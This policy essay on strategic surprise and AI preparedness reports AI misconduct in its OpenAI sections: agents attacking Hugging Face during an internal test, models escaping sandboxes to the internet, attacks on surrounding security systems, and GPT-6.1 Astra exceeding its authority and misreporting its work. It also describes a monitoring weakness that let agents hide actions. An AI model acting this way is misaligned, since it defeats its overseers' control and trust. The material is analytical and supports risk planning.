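Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It was well founded, since a well-placed Egyptian source had described it as Egypt's policy. But the analysts kept the assumption after President Anwar Sadat abandoned the policy in late 1972.

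In the spring of 1973, reports suggested that Egypt would attack Israel in May. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway, at considerable expense. No attack came, so Zeira had the better record the next time the two men disagreed.

The signs returned in September. King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal and called it an exercise. On October 1 a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a real crossing, but his superior did not forward the report. A few days later the families of Soviet advisers began leaving both countries.

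Early on October 6, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service reported that war would begin that day, around sunset. Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours' notice to call up reservists, who made up most of its army. Elazar wanted full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, while the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a smaller call-up. Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused the strike, for fear of losing American support. The attack began around 2 p.m. Israel eventually drove back both armies, but it lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

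The case supports Betts only in part. Until the last morning, the intelligence service itself was the most firmly convinced that war was not coming, and the politicians who relied on Zeira were following professional advice. They also asked him the wrong question, which was whether war was coming. If they had asked what was worth doing in case he was wrong, they could have called up part of the reserves days earlier without first agreeing on how likely war was.

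The Concept closely resembles the belief that China could not build a leading AI model without the best chips. In both cases, observers thought the other side had to meet a certain condition first. While that condition was unmet, they could dismiss signs that the other side was going ahead anyway.

### Choosing what to act on

John and Stein found that neither the US Department of Defense nor the agencies around it had a systematic way to decide which possible surprises to act on aggressively, which to treat more lightly and which to ignore for now. They distinguished "known surprises" from "surprising surprises". The evidence for a known surprise is clear, but preparing for it is difficult, expensive and sometimes contrary to an organisation's habits. In 2008 they put cyber, space and nuclear threats in this group. The evidence for a surprising surprise is less clear, and a government does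 not have the resources to pursue every candidate.

This distinction can help a planner avoid a lot of unnecessary study. AI systems that break into computer networks are now a known surprise, so funding repairs to old software will probably achieve more than another paper explaining the danger. For a mathematical shortcut that breaks encryption, more research may still be the best first step.

John and Stein also describe how assumptions survived in the Iraq war because senior political and military leaders were reluctant to question their initial beliefs until well into the conflict. News that the war was changing did not reach them in a form compelling enough to make them change course. John and Stein proposed an office that would give the department's leaders timely warnings and options for responding. It is much harder for a minister to do nothing about a warning when it comes with three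 priced options, because the minister has to choose among them or reject them all.

*Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, puts more of the blame on slow institutions. It argues that surprise usually results from "integration lag", in which events interact faster than governments can combine what their agencies know and decide what to do. In its example from Australia in 2017 and 2018, intelligence analysts had long seen that China's behaviour was becoming more hostile than its diplomacy suggested, but the departments responsible for good relations with China struggled to work this into their plans. Ministers had to make security decisions without timely, coordinated advice.

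Coyne and colleagues think that governments' usual practice of ranking separate threats by probability and consequence creates blind spots because it leaves out how the threats affect one another. For example, a ranked list might have one entry for AI models that can break into well-protected computers and another for models that ignore the limits of their task. A model that does both is much more dangerous than you would expect from either entry.

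A planner can study pairs of developments and still answer John and Stein's complaint that nobody chooses among threats, by pairing only the worst ones. A list of 30 developments contains 435 possible pairs, which is too many to study, but the ten worst make only 45. A small team could spend an afternoon on each of those within a few months.

The Australian report supports its main claim with examples and theory, but gives no count of how many surprises came from slow integration and how many from missing information. Intelligence practitioners wrote it, and they may find it easier to see faults in the rest of government than in intelligence collection. Still, others could test their proposal, which is for the government to measure how long agencies take to reach joint decisions in exercises and check each year whether the delays are getting shorter.

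### Dissenters, owners and reviews

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. An appointed dissenter, or devil's advocate, can disagree more safely because disagreeing is the job. But colleagues know this too, and can listen politely without changing their minds. Israel still had such a unit when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023.

Experiments give some support to using a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research found that people who heard a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than people who heard only an expert's recommendation. But in a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and several colleagues, people thought more creatively after hearing from someone who sincerely disagreed than from someone playing the role. Most such experiments use small groups with little at stake, so they are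 weak evidence about how a cabinet would decide. Still, they suggest looking first for an official or researcher who already disagrees, and appointing a devil's advocate only if there is none.

John and Stein want "red teams" to become the norm throughout the Department of Defense, including one that challenges top-level policy. A red team is a group that challenges a plan from an opponent's point of view. It probably works best if leaders have to respond to its criticisms in writing, because otherwise they can hold the exercise and then ignore the results.

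Every warning also needs an owner, a named person who must act on it, reject it with reasons or set a date to review it. A record might read: "Loss of common encryption. Owner: the deputy finance minister. Next decision: March 1." Naming an owner keeps ministries from waiting for each other to act. It fails if the owner has no money or authority, because it then only assigns blame.

After a surprise, asking why no plan existed is often more useful than looking for the person who missed the signal, which is what reviewers usually do. In reviewing the response to DeepSeek's R1, for example, they could ask why no department had prepared for a capable Chinese model, whatever odds it had assigned to one. A plan of a few pages would have taken very little effort. This approach is also less prone to hindsight bias, because reviewers don't have to show that anyone could have picked out the right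 clue.

R1 also supports direct contact between officials and researchers, since the researchers reportedly had a more accurate picture. A monthly conversation between a minister's adviser and five or six researchers would take little time. But many of the best-informed researchers work for companies with an interest in the minister's decision, so the group should include people from universities and from rival companies.

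None of these remedies removes the temptation to delay an expensive decision. Coyne and colleagues therefore recommend that Australia's cabinet agree in advance who may act in certain emergencies, and at what threshold. They would judge the arrangement by whether it reduces both late responses and rash ones.

### Settling the response in advance

An if-then commitment also sets the response in advance. The bank that needs three years to replace its encryption could adopt this one: "If anyone factors a 1,148-bit number of the kind our encryption uses, the head of security will start replacing it within 30 days, from a budget the board has already approved." The board would debate the cost before the replacement became urgent. Later, anyone who wanted to wait would have to argue openly for breaking the commitment.

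AI companies use such commitments for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

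| Step | Rule for the Critical cyber level | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Said on August 7 that it could not rule this out, and on September 1 that Astra met the threshold |
| Test | Benchmarks and expert assessment | Tested Astra on known flaws, on recent ones, and against a hardened browser and operating system |
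| Safeguard | Sufficiently minimise the risks, during development as well as before release | Isolated and monitored its work on Astra, and trained the model to refuse more requests |
| Decision | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders approve or reject, and a board committee oversees | Released Astra on September 3, with advanced cyber functions at first open only to a small group of testers |

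Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. While taking this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it broke out of the hardened browser and ran commands on the computer itself. It also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

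For the safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for misuse across several conversations. The calculation mainly shows how much depends on those other defences.

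OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that OpenAI had warned that Astra could evade human oversight in some situations.

### How the commitments held in 2026

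On August 7, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had reached its conclusion about the model only the night before. Unlike Israel's leaders in 1973, who waited for near-certainty, OpenAI treated its inability to rule out the danger as reason enough for a partial response.

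The framework did less to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, so the framework's rule about minimising risk during development did not apply to the agents that carried out the attack. They did the damage during an internal evaluation, before any decision about release. Even if a threshold is clear and the company obeys it, a model below it may still cause harm.

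After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold until August 28. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". It also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible for each warning or leaves that responsibility with someone less independent.

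The second pause followed another containment failure in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1.

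On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two groups had not verified that claim.

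OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of how the model behaved. According to Mediafax, it had become less inclined to avoid tasks, but it did not reliably stay within its authority or accurately report what it had done. In Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), Jain explained that the difficulty is getting a model to stay within a project's scope without becoming negligent when it meets an obstacle. Holding back a finished model costs a company money, so the decision is better evidence of its seriousness than any written promise.

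The capability threshold explains only part of what OpenAI did. The company cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities when it slowed down in August. The September pause followed an incident, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. If-then commitments should therefore cover behaviour as well as capability. For example, a developer could promise to stop a training run whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, however weak the model is.

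Companies can also change their promises. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework while still deciding how the existing version applied to Astra. That revision may well be stricter, but Anthropic loosened its own commitments in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

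Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the first stage of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision. He still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27 percent in six weeks.

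Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference shows how far a company thinks it can go while its competitors are free to continue, and why a voluntary commitment is most likely to fail when keeping it would hurt the company most.

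### Disputes over the threshold

Every if-then commitment depends on someone deciding that its condition has been met. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" systems that are "hardened" and "critical". In the expert tests that OpenAI described, Astra breached the defences of one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI took the cautious reading, but another developer, or OpenAI in a worse financial position, might not.

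Once a model has crossed the threshold, the question becomes whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's own leaders decide this, and they released Astra two days after classing it as Critical. That gave outsiders little time to challenge the company's judgement before the release, although it does not prove haste, because the leaders had been preparing for nearly four weeks by then.

A numerical threshold would seem harder to dispute. In late November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Lower is better. But companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and another into 150, and both give the whole passage the same probability. If the first has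 a perplexity of 4, the second has

4^(100/150) ≈ 2.5,

although neither predicts the passage better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside can verify them.

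The result of even a perfectly clear test depends partly on chance. Suppose the threshold is success on half of all tasks of a certain kind, and evaluators try 20. A model exactly at the threshold has a 41 percent chance of solving nine or fewer, and its developer could declare it safe. A stricter rule would clear a model only if it solved five or fewer, which a model at the threshold would do only 2 percent of the time. But the stricter rule would also produce more false alarms. A model that can do 30 percent of such tasks would fail to get clearance 58 percent of the time. The parties should choose between these rules before the test, when nobody knows whom the choice will favour.

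They also need an independent judge. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme the company announced on November 16 gives four organisations access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow remits, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the arrangement.

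Limits on what assessors may publish matter most when an employee tells them something the company disputes. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

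## Choosing what to prepare for under uncertainty

An evaluator's warning is of little use to a government that has no response ready. Preparations cost money and take time, so the government has to choose among them before any warning arrives. The usual method is to rank dangers by their probability multiplied by the harm they would do, and prepare for the highest-ranked first. The alternative is to start with the possible measures and prefer those that would help in many different futures.

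The second method is for *deep uncertainty*, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. For example, the two colleagues who estimated the chance that AI would break common encryption differed by a factor of 1,200, so one would put that development near the top of a ranked list and the other would leave it off.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, Britain's official risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, because the twentieth century had seen three, and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. Multiplying these gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is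 too high, because it combines the chance of any flu pandemic with the death toll of a very bad one, but a more careful estimate would probably still have kept flu near the top of the list of risks.

The ranking was sensible, and a pandemic did come, but the plans fitted it badly. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the flu preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns, according to the Inquiry findings quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. The government practically abandoned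 its 2011 flu plan as soon as the pandemic arrived.

The Inquiry blamed the list of scenarios. It held that officials could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen, and called the omission a fundamental error, which implies that the remedy is a better list. Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security, gave a House of Lords committee a different diagnosis. He thought governments should list specific dangers, but warned that they often damage their general ability to cope when they optimise for those dangers (UK Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2021).

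General plans can also fail, by being too vague. In 2019 the Welsh Government's corporate risk register did not mention pandemic flu and tried to use the term "disruption event" for every kind of emergency. Andrew Goodall, later the government's most senior official, admitted to the Inquiry that the risks had been too generalised and had probably given false assurance. Someone reading a plan for "disruption" would not know to buy test kits. Useful general measures are still concrete, such as a network of laboratories that can quickly start testing for a new virus.

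Britain now uses both methods. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes 95 risks, which officials place on a grid of likelihood and impact. It says the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. The register puts the chance of a pandemic within five years, including one from an unknown pathogen, at 5 to 25 percent. The old estimate of 3 percent a year comes to about 14 percent over five years, so the estimate has hardly changed. The main change is that planners no longer assume the disease will be flu.

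### Which AI risks the register leaves out

The register concentrates on acute risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response. It treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow challenge comparable to climate change, and officials analyse it separately. They must still show how AI worsens the acute risks, so an AI-assisted attack on a power company can be included under cyber attacks, but other AI developments are harder to include.

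| Rule | AI development that it tends to leave out |
|---|---|
| Officials assess malicious risks over two years | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, which specialists think may become possible in four years |
| They assess other risks over five years | Developers lose control of a kind of AI system that nobody expects to exist for eight years |
| They class AI as chronic | A model escapes its developer's control over a weekend |
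| They plan for the worst *plausible* version of each risk | The same escape, with consequences that most experts consider highly unlikely |

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. The House of Lords Library notes that the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, has also warned of autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. But a second register helps only if it leads to an emergency plan, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what capabilities the state would need.

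They also criticise the official assessment for excluding risks more than two years away and risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. Their sources for the minimum likelihood date from 2018 and 2021. The 2026 guide mentions no minimum, though its lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2 percent.

Any such probability floor has a flaw, because whether a danger passes it can depend on how finely the danger is divided. A danger with a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year passes easily, but if an official divides it into ten separate routes, each with a chance of 1 in 200,000, all ten fall below the floor and the danger disappears from the list.

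### Choosing between two measures

Suppose a government considers three scenarios, each causing 100 units of harm. In A, someone uses AI to break common encryption. In B, AI agents shut down hospital computers. In C, a faulty model stops most bank lending. The government can afford only one measure. A narrow measure, replacing the encryption, would prevent 80 units of harm in A and none in B or C. A general measure, keeping staff and equipment ready to run essential services by hand, would prevent 30 units in each scenario.

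If A has probability *p* and one of the three scenarios is certain to happen, the narrow measure prevents 80*p* units on average and the general one prevents 30. The narrow measure is better if

80*p* > 30, or *p* > 0.375.

The measure aimed at A has the higher expected benefit only if A holds more than 37.5 percent of the total probability. If all three scenarios are equally likely, it prevents about 27 units in expectation, and the general measure is slightly better. Officials who disagree about A's share can still agree on the choice if all their estimates fall on the same side of 37.5 percent.

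A government that refuses to use probabilities could instead compare each measure's worst result. The narrow measure might prevent nothing, while the general one always prevents 30, so the government would choose the general one. This rule is so cautious that it would lead to the same choice even if A were 99 percent likely.

Another rule looks at regret, the difference between what the chosen measure prevents and what the best available measure would have prevented.

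| Measure | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| General | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A government that wants the smallest maximum regret would choose the narrow measure. Here, the choice between narrow and general measures depends on the decision rule, though people often assume that planning without probabilities favours general ones.

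The regret rule can also change its ranking of two measures when a third is added. Suppose someone proposes special protection for hospital computers, which would prevent 90 units in B and none elsewhere. The narrow measure's regret in B rises to 90 and the general one's to 60, while the new measure's largest regret is 80. The general measure now wins, although neither of the first two has changed. A department could therefore influence the result by adding an option that nobody intends to choose.

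Splitting the money equally might avoid the problem. If half the budget achieved half the effect, the split would prevent 55 units in A and 15 in each of the others, and its largest regret would be only 25. For many measures, however, half the budget would achieve less than half the effect; a bank that has replaced half its encryption, for example, may still lose everything.

None of these rules accounts for scenarios the planners left out. The manual backup would probably help in such a scenario, while new encryption probably would not. Because any list of AI scenarios is sure to be incomplete, this is a better argument for general measures than the worst-case rule, and it justifies choosing a general measure even when a narrow one scores slightly better on the listed scenarios.

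### Rating what governments can do

Mengesha and colleagues extend this kind of comparison to a whole government. They ask what the state would need to do if, for example, an unreleased frontier model copied itself onto rented computers today. Officials don't need to estimate how likely the event is before working out who would notice it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need. Defence and civil emergency planners have used this approach for years, and Dutch flood planners use a related one.

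The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. They wanted to avoid a list dominated by current news. They mention a set of 15 American planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 of which were about terrorism, and say this skewed the resulting plans. So they varied the scenarios in each class along three yes-or-no axes. For cyber threats, the axes were whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, and when several fitted, they chose a more severe one. Filling every combination in all four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

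They then listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
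| How much would it help? | Three levels, from negligible to major |
| How much damage would using it do? | Three levels, from money and effort only to severe harm |

Mengesha and colleagues scored each capability by the share of scenarios in which it met a given decision rule. They tried five rules, so the results can serve governments with quite different priorities.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
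|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe damage |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe damage |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The paper also calls the load-bearing rule "minimax", but that term normally means making the largest possible loss as small as possible. "No-regret" usually describes a measure that is worth its cost in every future considered, but this rule does not take cost into account, so an absurdly expensive capability could pass.

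Mobilising the state's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which institutional mobilisation met in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containment of AI systems already in use led with 32 percent. With 28 scenarios, those shares would be one scenario and nine. Coordination helps in almost every scenario but rarely decides the outcome. A government that funded only the measures that ranked highest under the no-regret rule might be well organised and still have no way to shut down a dangerous system.

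The ratings also suggest that governments cannot rely much on improvising. For all but one of the capabilities, raters usually judged that a government would have to prepare in advance. The shortfall was larger for loss of control (62 percent) and concentration of power (57 percent) than for biological threats (38 percent) and cyber threats (36 percent), where existing institutions could do more.

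In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole response would work only

0.9¹² ≈ 28 percent

of the time. This complicates the advice to spread money across many futures. A government could improve each capability a little and still fail, because one missing capability might be enough to defeat the response.

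The researchers stress that these results are illustrative. Members of the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. Rating all 65 would mean judging 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, with five questions for most pairs. The scenarios also lean towards rapid AI progress. When the team compared them with five possible worlds that the UK's Government Office for Science had described for 2030, only 14 percent fitted the one with the slowest progress.

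The agreement among the rules is less impressive than it looks, because some of it comes from overlap between them. Anything that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" also passes "no-regret", and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing". The researchers hope that a government could act before it has settled its attitude to risk, but showing this would require agreement among rules that differ more, including one that takes money into account.

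The method also doesn't specify when to buy a capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests triggers that could fill this gap. If AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. A planning office could agree to redo its ratings whenever either happens.

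### How much to spend

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* cites research in which disaster reduction saved, on average, about four times what it cost. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, of a Cambridge University centre for communicating risk and evidence, told the committee that governments neglect it anyway because any particular disaster is unlikely during one government's term, and the public may see preparation for an event that never comes as waste. The fourfold return is an average for disasters in general, so it is weak evidence about the return on preparing for AI developments with no precedent.

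In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tries to answer the question for the extreme case, in which AI might kill everyone. He starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on saving a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

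In his model, people go through a dangerous period of ten years. At the end, AI either kills everyone or does no harm. Until then they divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

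The full model gives a much larger answer, 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. It places no value on future generations. The jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes mainly from the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. It works out at 0.275 in the full model, more than 27 times the cautious figure.

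| Change from the full model's basic assumptions | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Initial risk of 0.1 percent | 0 |

At the level in the first row, each American would give up about $13,400 a year to reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The last row shows that, with the other assumptions unchanged, the recommended spending is zero once the risk is below roughly a quarter of 1 percent, because the money would achieve too little.

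Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Each simulation calculates the best spending for someone who knows the true risk and how well the money works. A real government knows neither and has to pick one sum, so the average is not quite a recommendation. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

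The model is most useful for showing that the parties need to argue about the size of the risk. Two people can accept its economics and still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The model covers only extinction, while most surprises on a planner's list would leave nearly everyone alive.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worth its cost on its own. Suppose a country with an income of 100 would pay up to 40 to prevent any one of three disasters, and preventing each one costs 35. Each project is worth its cost when considered alone, but all three together cost 105, and even two would leave the country only 30 to live on.

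The benefits of different projects also depend on each other. If two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival is 25 percent. Removing one danger raises it to 50 percent, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other adds another 50 points. It could therefore make sense to fund both projects or neither, but not just one.

Martin and Pindyck applied their analysis to seven threats, including a deadly virus, bioterrorism and floods. The best combination to avert depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are, as a chart reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows. City AM's *Avoiding armageddon* explains that the ordinary cost-benefit test still works when projects are few and small compared with the economy, so a bank replacing its encryption can use it. A programme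 costing 15.8 percent of GDP is too large for that test, and a government would have to weigh it together with its spending on pandemics and war.

### The case against heavy preparation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI, like electricity, to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time for ordinary regulation and adaptation. They expect this slow pace because a new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work, before it has much effect. Hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous change especially slowly.

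If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, heavy preparation for a sudden jump would be wasteful and could do harm. A government that feared superintelligence might allow only a few approved companies to build powerful models. Those companies would gain enormous power, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everyone who relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient and fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

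Daniel Castro, of a technology think tank, also criticised the UK's approach, writing that Britain was misguided to emphasise existential risks over practical, pro-innovation policy, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* (2024). Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that official incentives encourage overreaction, because regulators have to answer for harm they fail to prevent but not for benefits they block.

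The benefits lost by stopping AI could be very large. Jones (2025), in a set of slides, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. If extra income loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer, they should accept a risk of 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, stopping it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Even quite cautious people should then accept a risk of about 25 percent, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

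Another objection is that tiny probabilities of huge losses can be used to justify spending on invented risks. If someone describes a way for AI to kill all 8 billion people and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss is eight lives, or $80 million at $10 million each. By inventing a hundred such stories, the same person could justify spending $8 billion without evidence for any of them.

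### How far the objections go

The objection about tiny probabilities applies to invented dangers, but not to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A safeguard against an invented danger might itself have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and without evidence nobody can say whether it is more likely to prevent one. Jones's model assigns each life a finite value and estimates what the spending would achieve. Under its basic assumptions, the best amount to spend against a one-in-a-thousand risk is zero. Those who want to spend heavily have to argue that the risk is larger than that, or that safety measures work better than Jones assumes.

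Jones's calculation about curing disease compares developing AI with not developing it, but most preparation doesn't require choosing between the two. If a developer spends three extra months on security, people wait three months longer for any cures, and some may die in that time, but society does not give up the cures. The slides are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a short delay.

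Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that adoption is slow, which should make planners sceptical of scenarios in which every ministry hands its work to AI within a year. The point is less reassuring about harm that does not require adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so the attack did not depend on any customer buying them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defenders can also use AI to find security flaws. But hospitals that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to adopt AI defences, and attackers can use AI without waiting for institutional approval.

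The two sides disagree less about policy than about forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the worst fears are wrong, and so do planners who work under deep uncertainty. Repairing old software would be one such policy. The two sides mainly disagree about expensive measures that are valuable only if a jump occurs.

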